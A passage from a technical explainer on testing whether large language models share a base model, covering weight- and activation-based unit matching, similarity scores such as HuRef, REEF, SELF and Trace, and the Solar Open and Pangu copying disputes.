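Real blocks have far too many possible orders to count this way. For a block with 8,192 units, the number in the smaller Llama 3.2 models, the number of orders has more than 28,000 digits. The researchers instead convert r to a p-value with a standard approximation, the t-distribution, so a single comparison can give a p-value smaller than any practical number of shuffles could produce.

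The last step combines the p-values from all L blocks by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

X = −2 Σ ln pₗ.

For independent models, X follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2L degrees of freedom). Modest evidence in many blocks can add up to strong evidence overall. If each of 32 blocks had a p-value of 0.05, the combined p-value would be about 10⁻¹⁴. Fisher's method requires the p-values to be independent under the null hypothesis, and they are, because the units of each block can be shuffled separately.

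Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that compares activations instead of weights. They ran random tokens through both models, recorded each hidden unit's output for every token, and paired the units whose outputs were most alike.

### Results on known families

The main trial covered 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. They belonged to six families, each descended from a model trained from scratch. Of the 210 pairs, 69 were related and 141 were independent. Both matching methods gave all 69 related pairs p-values too small for the software to represent. The p-values of the independent pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The table shows some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B.

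| Compared with Llama 2 7B | True relationship | Distance, 99 shuffles | Matching by weights | Matching by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.1 | Independent | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | Related | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
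| Code Llama 7B | Related | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma 7B | Related | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Orca 2 7B | Related | 0.01 | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ | < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

Names and outputs would both have been poor guides to these relationships. Meta's original LLaMA and Llama 2 are independent despite having the same developer and architecture, and of the two Vicuna releases, only v1.5 comes from Llama 2. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models' probabilities for the next token, the original LLaMA was the closest of these eight models to Llama 2. Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, was farther from it than LLaMA and Amber were.

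The test also worked in harder cases. It detected Llemma's shared base despite another 750 billion tokens of training, and it did not falsely flag two OLMo models trained the same way from different random starting weights.

Exact p-values let an investigator choose the rate of false alarms in advance. At a threshold of 0.01, about one in a hundred independent pairs will be flagged as related, so someone who compares a model with 100 possible ancestors should expect about one false match. Unit matching gives related models such small p-values that the investigator can easily avoid false matches by setting a much stricter threshold.

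In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model, miqu-1-70b, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without explaining its origin. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon said that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu-1-70b with Llama 2 70B and again got a p-value too small to represent. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, gave p-values of 0.571 and 0.539, which are no evidence of a shared base.

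Mensch had already confirmed the model's origin, so this was a check against a known answer. The leaked weights had been rounded to save memory, and the test worked on a version converted back to an ordinary format. Mensch used "pretraining" for a run that started from another company's weights, so the word doesn't always mean training from scratch.

### When someone has reordered the units

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its hidden units after fine-tuning. The model will behave exactly as before, but its units will no longer line up with those of its base. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports that shuffling the feed-forward units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 removed more than 93% of the plain cosine similarity between their weights and those of their bases.

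Besides shuffling the weights, a developer can disguise a copied model by rotating the lists of numbers that its blocks pass to one another and adjusting the surrounding weights so that the outputs stay exactly the same. When Zhu and colleagues did this to Llama 2 and compared the result with the original, matching by weights gave a p-value of 0.517 and matching by activations gave 0.323, so neither test detected the relationship. A large p-value is therefore good evidence of independence only if nobody has tampered with the weights.

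For such cases, the researchers designed a test they call robust. It matches the units of the two models twice, once by their gates and once by their up weights, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Suppose someone shuffles the eight toy units of a descendant into the scrambled order shown earlier. The correlation between that order and the original order, 1 to 8, is 0.048. But matching by gates and matching by up weights will both give the partners 5, 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 4, so the correlation between the two matchings is 1.

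This works because each unit multiplies the output of its gate by the output of its up weights. Moving a gate without its up weights would generally change the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reorder the gates separately and keep the same outputs, but have not proved it.

The robust test compares activations, so it can also handle models of different sizes. Llama 3.1 8B represents a token with 4,096 numbers between blocks and Llama 3.2 3B uses 3,072, so their lists of weights differ in length and the cosine similarity between them is undefined. But if the investigator runs the same 1,000 tokens through both models, every hidden unit in either model produces a list of 1,000 activations, and these lists can be compared. If one model has fewer hidden units than the other, the investigator fills the gap with zeros.

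### Why the robust test has no exact p-value

Shuffling one model's units changes the gate matching and the up matching in the same way, so their agreement stays the same. Every shuffled copy would get the same score as the original, so the original could not be ranked against them. Two independent models could also, in principle, show some agreement if training tended to produce the same kinds of units in both, pairing similar gates with similar up weights, a gap that the proof for the simpler test does not have.

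Zhu and colleagues therefore checked the robust test empirically. Its values for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, and all 69 related pairs had values too small to represent. One independent pair, LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, scored 0.049. That would be a false alarm at the common 0.05 threshold, but one is unsurprising among 141 pairs.

An even spread of p-values in this sample suggests that thresholds such as 0.05 are reliable, but it can't establish that a p-value of one in a million occurs only once in a million independent pairs. The 141 pairs also overlap heavily, since they come from only 21 models in six families. This uncertainty didn't affect the results because the gap between the two groups was so wide.

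*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) takes another route to a p-value that allows for reordering. It calculates a matrix that relates the two models' weights, finds the reordering that fits this matrix best, and multiplies the resulting p-value by n!, the number of reorderings it could have chosen. Here n is the number of values that represent a token between blocks. The logarithm of the corrected p-value is roughly

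ln(n!) − c²/2,

where c measures how well the best reordering fits. For related models c can be about 0.4n. With n = 4,096, the correction adds only about 30,000, while c²/2 is about 1.3 million, so the evidence remains overwhelming.

This calculation uses a stricter null hypothesis than Zhu and colleagues do. It assumes that the matrix for unrelated models is completely random, which may not be true if separate training runs on similar text produce similar structures. A very small p-value could then result from similar training rather than a shared base. The shuffle test doesn't have this problem, because it assumes only that the starting weights were independent.

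### Retrained and replaced layers

Zhu and colleagues also tried to defeat the robust test by retraining layers. They replaced one feed-forward layer of Vicuna 7B v1.5 with a randomly initialized layer twice as wide, then trained the new layer to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. They did this separately for each of the model's 32 layers. The test's value for the retrained layer compared with Llama 2 was below 10⁻¹⁷⁰ for every layer except layer 31, where the new layer had reproduced the old one's outputs poorly and the value was still about 10⁻²⁶.

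This makes the test hard to evade, but it also makes a positive result harder to interpret. The retrained layer started from new random numbers, so it inherited no weights, yet it matched the original. Training it to copy the old layer's outputs was apparently enough to make it develop corresponding units. A match in one layer can therefore mean that somebody trained that layer to imitate another model's layer. Most distillation uses only a model's final outputs, which constrains the internal layers much less, but a developer who distilled the internal layers one by one might produce matches without copying any weights.

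The researchers used the same effect to test models without gates. GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, has a simpler feed-forward part, so they trained a small gated layer to imitate each model's first feed-forward layer and compared the replacements. Three descendants of GPT-2 had values between about 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻⁷⁵. GPT-2 and its predecessor, which are independent, had a value of 0.359.

### Tracing partly inherited weights

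A smaller model may inherit selected parts of a larger one. Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that the company made the 1B and 3B models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (removing parts of the network), then training them further with token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Comparing architectures would probably have suggested no shared base, since the models differ in layer count and hidden size.

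To find the inherited layers, Zhu and colleagues ran the robust test on every pair of layers, one from the larger model and one from the smaller. They counted a value below 0.0001 as a match. Comparing the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B takes 896 tests. If the values behave like p-values, chance would produce about 0.09 false matches.

The test matched all 28 layers to layers in the original model, in the same order. Meta appears to have removed layers 11, 17, 23 and 29. It also reduced each remaining feed-forward layer from 14,336 hidden units to 8,192. For the first layer, the test suggests that the units Meta kept came from throughout the original layer rather than from one end.

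The researchers traced other pruned models in the same way, including one that NVIDIA made from Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta also reports. They used stricter thresholds for some of these comparisons.

| Pruned model | Ancestor | Layers traced | Layers apparently kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | All except 11, 17, 23 and 29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 1–6, then 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, then 31 and 32 |
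| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | All, but narrower |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | All of 1–8, then a selection up to 32 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B (depth-pruned) | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 1–15 and 32 |

The test found no match for three layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the twelfth to fourteenth. The regular spacing of the matches for earlier layers suggests that these three came from layers 24, 27 and 30 of the larger model, in which case the test missed real matches. Heavy pruning followed by long training can evidently hide a layer's origin, so the lack of a match in one layer is weak evidence that the developer trained it from new random weights.

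Developers also combine inherited layers with new ones. StripedHyena-Nous-7B is a hybrid model whose architecture differs from Mistral 7B's, but some of its layers came from Mistral 7B. Zhu and colleagues applied unit matching separately to each weight matrix in its first block. The p-value was about 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for one of the attention matrices and about 10⁻¹⁶ for the embedding table, but 0.517 for the gates and 0.716 for the up weights. A test of only the gates and up weights would have missed the connection in this block.

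When only part of a model may be inherited, as with Solar Open 2, an investigator should test different kinds of weights separately. Developers can also add layers to a model. *FNF* (2026) describes how an earlier model, Solar-10.7B, began with the weights of Mistral 7B and grew from 32 layers to 48. For a model like this, comparing only layers at the same position could miss some of the matches, but comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other should find them.

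### What a small p-value leaves open

A tiny p-value is strong evidence that two models have a common source, but it does not measure how much they share. Suppose 31 blocks of a model are unrelated to another model's and have p-values typical of independent blocks, while one inherited block has a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰. Fisher's method would combine them into a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰. A model with one copied layer can therefore look as conclusively related as a lightly fine-tuned full copy. The layer-by-layer results are more informative because they show where the models match, but they do not show how closely the weights still agree.

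The tests also cannot show which model descends from which. Llemma is a fine-tuned version of Code Llama, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and all three pairings give p-values near zero. Two sister models fine-tuned from a third would also give a p-value near zero. Zhu and colleagues leave reconstructing complete family trees to future work.

Other researchers have tried to determine which model descends from which, but their assumptions are difficult to meet when developers disclose little. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) tries to identify parents and children from weights alone. It gives each fine-tuned model exactly one parent and requires every model in a tree to have the same architecture, which excludes pruned models such as Llama 3.2 3B. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also assumes that no model in the tree is missing,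 but a company may keep private the checkpoint that links two of its products. However, an investigator doesn't need to know the direction of descent to decide whether two models share a base.

The tests can't distinguish a shared base from a shared random initialization. The null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights, so two models that began with the same random weights are not independent even if their developer pretrained them separately. For example, some Pythia models started from the same weights but were trained on text in different orders. Their hidden units began in the same order, and if training preserved enough of that order, unit matching would give a small p-value even though the models share no pretrained checkpoint.

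Two commercial models could also share an initialization if a company used the same architecture, random seed and software for both pretraining runs. An outsider who found a tiny p-value would then need other evidence, such as training records, to rule out that the models shared only their initialization. Weight distance may not reveal what else the runs had in common, as Tang and colleagues found with the mislabelled Pythia models.

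The risk of trait transmission depends on whether two models share a base or only a random initialization. Number lists carried preferences between Pythia models much less reliably when the models shared only a random initialization than when they shared a base.

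## Weight-similarity scores and two public disputes over them

Most methods for comparing two models' weights give a similarity score but no error rate. Unit matching is an exception, since it can give an exact p-value. For attention weights, nobody knows in advance how similar two independent models should be, so a score of 0.93 could be strong evidence of a shared base or an ordinary result for unrelated models. The only way to find out is to calculate the same score for pairs of models whose origins are known. In 2025 and 2026, two public accusations of copying relied on high scores that turned out to be common among unrelated models.

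### Weight products that survive reordering

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of weight matrices. In each attention layer, a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K jointly determine how strongly one token draws on another. Only their product matters for this, so someone disguising a copied model could double all the query weights and halve all the key weights without changing its outputs. More generally, they could multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix C and make the opposite change to W_K, because

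(W_Q C)(C⁻¹ W_Kᵀ) = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

To calculate the score, the investigator chooses some tokens, puts each model's embeddings for them in the rows of a matrix E, and works out

E W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

for each model. Reordering the numbers that represent a token changes E and the weight matrices in matching ways, so this result stays the same too. HuRef calculates similar products from other attention weights and from the feed-forward weights. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' results.

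HuRef works well on lightly trained descendants but less well after long training. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) lists scores above 0.99 for three fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, but only 0.255 for Code Llama and 0.226 for Llemma. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) calculated HuRef scores for 27 independent pairs in *Who Built This Model?*, and 26 of them fell between −0.10 and 0.09, but Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B scored 0.385. If the two sets of scores are comparable, no threshold can classify all these pairs correctly, because this independent pair scored higher than two related ones.

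An accuser can also raise the score by choosing the tokens. Zhang and colleagues used a search algorithm to find tokens that made the unrelated models Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 rounds, the search had raised their similarity score from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

### Similarity of internal representations

REEF, another method from 2024, compares how two models represent the same texts internally. The investigator runs a set of texts through both models and records the list of numbers that represents each text's last token at a chosen layer. These lists may differ in length and order between the models, so REEF compares them indirectly, using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

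For each model, the investigator subtracts the average list from every list, then takes the inner product of each pair of lists. This gives an n × n table of which texts the model represents in similar ways. If K and L are the two models' tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

which is the cosine similarity between the tables. Reordering or rotating a model's internal numbers doesn't change the inner products, so it doesn't change CKA.

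Under REEF, a score below 0.5 is a sign that two models are unrelated. Heavily trained descendants of Llama 2 score above 0.99, but unrelated models can also score high. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied REEF's original settings to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models. Related pairs averaged 0.843 and unrelated pairs 0.718. Every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, and some scored higher than some related pairs.

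Part of the problem is a statistical bias. Tang, Wu and colleagues generated two sets of 200 random lists, each 8,192 numbers long, and got a CKA of 0.976 between them. Long random lists are nearly perpendicular to one another, so almost the only large entries in each table are on the diagonal, where a list meets itself. For n random lists of length d, the diagonal entries are about d and the others are typically about √d in size. The diagonal therefore adds nd² to the numerator, while the other entries mostly cancel. In the denominator they are squared and can't cancel, which gives

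CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n) = 8,192 / 8,392 ≈ 0.976.

A corrected formula that leaves out the diagonal brought the score down to 0.001.

The correction didn't fix REEF, however. Unrelated pairs still averaged 0.646 and related pairs 0.801, and the two groups overlapped. For example, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B, from which it does not descend, and 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. Training seems to cause much of the similarity. The average corrected score across the seven pretrained models was 0.69, but it fell to 0.46 when the researchers replaced all their weights with random ones. Models that learn from similar text probably represent it in similar ways.

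REEF scores also depend on the choice of texts. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models, the scores were 0.19 to 0.24 on questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but 0.59 to 0.68 on sentences from film reviews. The TruthfulQA scores are also far below those that Tang, Wu and colleagues found, though both teams used 200 questions and the same layer. The teams tested different models and may have extracted the representations slightly differently. An investigator therefore can't safely apply a threshold such as 0.5 from one study to another.

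### Singular values and spectral signatures

SELF, Zhang and colleagues' method, needs no texts or chosen tokens. It uses the singular values and eigenvalues of matrices. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and eigenvalues measure the stretch along directions that the matrix does not turn. For each of a model's first eight layers, SELF takes the 256 largest singular values of W_Q W_Kᵀ and the 256 largest eigenvalues of W_Qᵀ W_K. It scales each set to a standard length, then adds up the absolute differences between the two models. The result is a distance, so a lower number means more similar models, unlike with the other scores.

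The table compares Llama 2 7B with its descendants and with unrelated models. The HuRef range in the last row comes from Chen and colleagues, and everything else from Zhang and colleagues.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Further training, in tokens | HuRef | REEF | SELF distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 370 million | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 7B | 13 billion | 0.500 | 0.997 | 1.2 |
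| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.255 | 0.995 | 12.7 |
| Llemma 7B | 700 billion | 0.226 | 0.996 | 12.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Pruned, then trained further | 0.351 | 0.968 | 16.8 |
| Unrelated models | – | −0.10 to 0.38 | 0.19 to 0.68 | 34.5 to 108.4 |

SELF classifies two models as related if their distance is below 24. In the main trial, related models were less than 21 apart and unrelated ones more than 34. A pruned version of Llama 2 that had received no further training came closer to the threshold, at 23.3. Zhang and colleagues chose 24 because it gave the highest accuracy, 99.6%, on LeafBench, a set of 65 models from seven bases. Since they used the same benchmark to choose the threshold and measure accuracy, that figure is probably a little too high. The exact choice made little difference because any threshold from 22 to 26 gave an accuracy above 99%.

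The choice of layers had a much bigger effect. When the researchers used the last eight layers instead of the first eight, some unrelated models were closer together than some related ones. On LeafBench, SELF also missed a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

An investigator can also set a threshold by choosing a false-alarm rate. On LeafBench, with each method's threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated pairs, SELF found 97.9% of related pairs, HuRef 88.8% and REEF 62.7%. The investigator can expect similar error rates only for pairs that resemble those in the benchmark.

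Chen and colleagues propose a simpler spectral score, which they call Trace. For each weight matrix in each layer, they take the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. That sum equals the sum of the squared weights, so they don't need to calculate the singular values. This gives each model a list for each of seven types of matrix, such as query or key, with one number per layer. To compare models of different depths, Chen and colleagues stretch the shorter model's lists by interpolation. They then correlate the two models' lists for each type and average the seven results.

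The 27 independent pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.62. Ten pairs of different-sized models from one series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, scored between 0.45 and 0.93. The lowest score for a pair with a shared base was 0.997, so any threshold between 0.930 and 0.997 would have separated the shared-base pairs from all the others. But each shared-base pair consisted of a model and an ordinary post-trained version of it. None included a descendant trained as heavily as Llemma, so a score of 0.95 would be hard to interpret.

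Lower Trace scores also seem fragile. When Chen and colleagues added slight random noise to the weights, the scores for shared-base pairs barely changed, but the score for Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral fell from 0.868 to 0.426, and the score for Gemma 2B and 7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029.

The same paper's second measure compares the directions of each matrix's strongest singular components and focuses on those that agree least. It gives Qwen3-4B and its instruction-tuned version a score of 0.208, against 0.998 on Trace. The low score reflects how far post-training rotated parts of the weights, not a separate origin.

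### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

In January 2026 a high similarity score led to a false accusation against Upstage, the South Korean developer of the Solar models. Upstage had presented Solar Open 100B on December 30 as part of a government project to develop independent Korean models. Five teams were competing, and the government was about to eliminate one. According to KoreaTechDesk, the science ministry required evidence that each model had started from random weights and had a traceable training history.

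On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the rival startup Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Zhipu AI. He cited the similarity between the two models' normalization weights. A normalization step scales the numbers that represent a token to a standard size, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Developers usually start these weights at 1, and most remain positive throughout training.

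Reports of the similarity differ. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* gives 96.8% "in certain sections" of the model, and KoreaTechDesk describes the same figure as a cosine similarity. Sionic AI's later reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, gives the original finding as 0.99. None of them explains the difference, but both figures could be correct for different layers. If two unrelated lists of weights have the same average m and standard deviation s, their cosine similarity is about

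m² / (m² + s²).

This gives 0.99 if the weights typically vary by 10% around their average, and 0.968 if they vary by 18%. Unrelated models could easily produce either figure.

A small example shows why cosine similarity is misleading here. Suppose one model has normalization weights (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and another has (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Their inner product is 0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99 = 2.98, and each list has a squared length of 0.81 + 1.00 + 1.21 = 3.02. The cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or about 0.987, even though each model's largest weight is in the same position as the other's smallest.

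The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average before making the same calculation. That leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1). Their inner product is −0.02 and their squared lengths are both 0.02, so the correlation is −1, which means the two patterns are exact opposites.

Sionic AI found the same problem when it recalculated its own result. With the averages removed, the correlation between Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air was only about 0.01. GLM-4.5-Air's correlation was about 1.0 with INTELLECT-3, which descends from it, and about 0.02 with Microsoft's unrelated Phi model. Sionic AI concluded that normalization weights alone can't establish whether one model derives from another.

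That caution also applies to low correlations. In INTELLECT-3, the pattern survived one developer's training, but Upstage trained Solar Open on about 20 trillion tokens, which might have erased more of any inherited pattern. Showing that Solar Open was independent therefore required other evidence.

On January 2, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and intermediate checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, in a session the company also streamed on YouTube. KoreaTechDesk reports that the model's prediction error had started high and gradually fallen. A copy of GLM-4.5-Air would already have been good at predicting text, so its error should have started much lower. These records were stronger evidence than any of the similarity scores, if the checkpoints really led to the released model.

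Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quotes Kim's claim that normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) supports this figure. It lists 48 layers and a hidden size of 4,096, which, with the usual two normalization steps per layer, makes about 393,000 weights out of 102.6 billion. But according to Digital Today, Kim also took the figure to show that the other 99.9996% of the model was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because the comparison covered only the normalization weights. KoreaTechDesk reports instead that 0.0004% of the parameters matched, apparently confusing the share compared with the share that agreed.

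Kim also pointed out that the two models had different tokenizers. They shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar Open's vocabulary, whereas he said tokenizers from one family usually share more than 70%. The percentage depends on which vocabulary it is measured against, since the same 80,000 tokens are about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary. The mismatch was some evidence against copying, but not conclusive.

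Ko had meanwhile deleted the report and argued instead that the models' token embeddings had almost the same distribution. He attributed this to similar architectures and said Upstage seemed to have used most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code. Upstage replied that major developers don't publish their training code. Upstage's technical report does say that the company kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so some resemblance in architecture was to be expected.

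On January 3, Ko apologized and said he had published the allegation before doing further internal checks and cross-verification. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, writes that the dispute ended with a public apology and technical verification.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025 ended less clearly. Huawei released the model's weights on June 30. A group calling itself HonestAGI then published an analysis on GitHub, in which it alleged that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into one with many experts by copying its weights and training it further.

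The group's paper is Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. For every layer, the authors calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices: query, key, value and output. This gave each model four lists, with one number per layer in each. They scaled the lists to a common average and spread, then calculated the correlations between the two models:

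| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

The score measures whether the spread of the weights rises and falls at similar depths in the two networks, without comparing individual weights. A correlation of 0.927 therefore does not mean that 92.7% of the weights match. Two independent models could also have a high correlation because developers initialize and train layers in similar ways.

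Yoon and colleagues tested the method on some models of known origin. The profiles hardly changed when NVIDIA fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, or when other developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for reasoning. They also remained similar when Alibaba upcycled its 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the test case closest to the alleged copying. Most other pairs in a comparison of 12 models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's feed-forward layers also had profiles similar to Qwen2.5-14B's.

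The group noticed that Pangu's tokenizer differed from Qwen's and guessed that Huawei had given random embeddings to the tokens that did not match. That is technically possible, but the guess only reconciled the accusation with evidence against it, without supporting it.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5. It said it had developed Pangu in-house and trained it from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, without continuing the training of another company's model (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright notices (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). Shared code would explain a copyright notice but doesn't show where the weights came from. Neither news report mentions Huawei releasing training logs or checkpoints,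 as Upstage did six months later. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though archived copies remain.

The most serious problem with the 0.927 figure emerged when Chen and colleagues applied the same score to their 27 independent pairs. Five pairs scored at least as high:

| Independent pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.956 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.952 |
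| Yi 6B and DeepSeek LLM 7B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.931 |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.928 |

Each of these pairs includes a Mistral or DeepSeek model. Yoon and colleagues included neither in their comparison, which consisted mostly of Qwen and Llama models, so 0.927 looked more exceptional than it was. Llama 2 7B and 13B scored even higher, at 0.984, although Meta pretrained them separately.

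If about 5 in 27 unrelated pairs score as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the score's likelihood ratio is at most about 27/5, or 5.4, even if every upcycled descendant would score that high. This is only modest support for a shared base. The estimate is rough because the 27 pairs involve only eight models.

The known relatives tested by Chen and colleagues all scored at least 0.997, well above Pangu. This gap isn't good evidence for Huawei, because none of those models had been through anything like upcycling followed by training on 13 trillion tokens, the amount reported for Pangu. A fairer comparison would need several models with a similar history.

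Chen and colleagues did not test Pangu against Qwen2.5-14B, so their results show how unreliable the accusers' score is but do not settle whether the accusation was true. Running Trace on the two models would be only a partial check, because for the attention matrices it measures nearly the same thing as the accusers' score. The weights in a matrix usually average close to zero, which makes their standard deviation almost proportional to the quantity Trace uses. Unit matching would be more informative, and it is possible because both models' weights are public. Experts copied from Qwen2.5-14B should contain hidden units that correspond to those in its feed-forward layers, unless later training has erased the match.

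### Known relatives and known strangers

An investigator should report the scores of known relatives and known strangers beside the score of any disputed pair. The two disputes look quite different when presented this way:

| Score | Disputed pair | Known relatives | Known strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of normalization weights | Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air: 0.01 | INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air: 1.0 | Phi and GLM-4.5-Air: 0.02 |
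| Correlation of attention-weight spread | Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B: 0.927 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.48 to 0.96 |

The comparison models known to share a base should have changed from it about as much as the alleged copy would have. If the accusation involves pruning or trillions of tokens of further training, a lightly fine-tuned chatbot is a poor comparison. The comparison models known to be unrelated should resemble the disputed models in size, architecture and age. They should include separately pretrained models from a single developer, since these tend to be the most alike.

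Researchers also need to check whether the comparison models are in fact related or unrelated. Chen and colleagues classify Mistral 7B and Mixtral as models from the same series that don't share a base. But on a score that aligns the two models' attention matrices directly, this pair reached 0.67, while the other nine same-series pairs stayed below 0.09. Mixtral may therefore have inherited weights from Mistral 7B. If so, a method that correctly reported a shared base for this pair would be marked wrong.

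The number of unrelated models available for comparison limits how low a false-alarm rate the investigator can claim. If none of 27 independent comparisons reaches the disputed score, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence (0.895²⁷ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 comparisons without a false alarm, and more if the same few models appear in many of the pairs.

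The investigator should choose the layers, any input texts and the threshold before calculating the disputed score. Otherwise it's easy to keep trying settings until two models look related, as the search for misleading HuRef tokens did deliberately.

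## Testing a model through its interface

If either model is closed, the investigator can't compare weights and has to work from the closed model's replies to queries. Most tests for this come from researchers who want to help companies prove that someone has reused their model, so the question is usually whether a closed model, the suspect, descends from a particular ancestor. Some tests require the ancestor's training record or weights, while others require only query access to both models.

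### Correlating probabilities with training order

A language model remembers text from late in its training better than text from early on, because later changes to the weights partly overwrite earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test for anyone who knows the order in which the ancestor received its training text. They take a random sample of training examples, measure the probability that the suspect assigns to each, and calculate

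φ = ρ(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where xᵢ is an example, tᵢ is its position in the training order, p(xᵢ) is the suspect's probability for it, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. If the suspect descends from the ancestor, later examples should tend to have higher probabilities, which makes φ positive.

Some passages are easier than others for any model to predict, and this variation can hide the effect. The researchers therefore subtract the log-probability that an independent reference model assigns to the same passage. When they tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on 20 million tokens of its own training text, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model. It fell to 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same text in a different order, but only to 0.008 when the reference was Llama 3 8B.

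The p-value is exact if the ancestor's developer shuffled the training text, which is normal practice. If the suspect has no connection to the training run, its probabilities can't depend on which shuffle the developer used, so the real order is no more likely than any other to give a high correlation. The reasoning is the same as for shuffled hidden units, and it holds even if the suspect learned from the same documents in a different order.

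If the suspect model is unrelated, φ has a standard deviation of about 1/√n over n examples. The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 100,000 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.003, and a correlation of 0.02 would have a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰.

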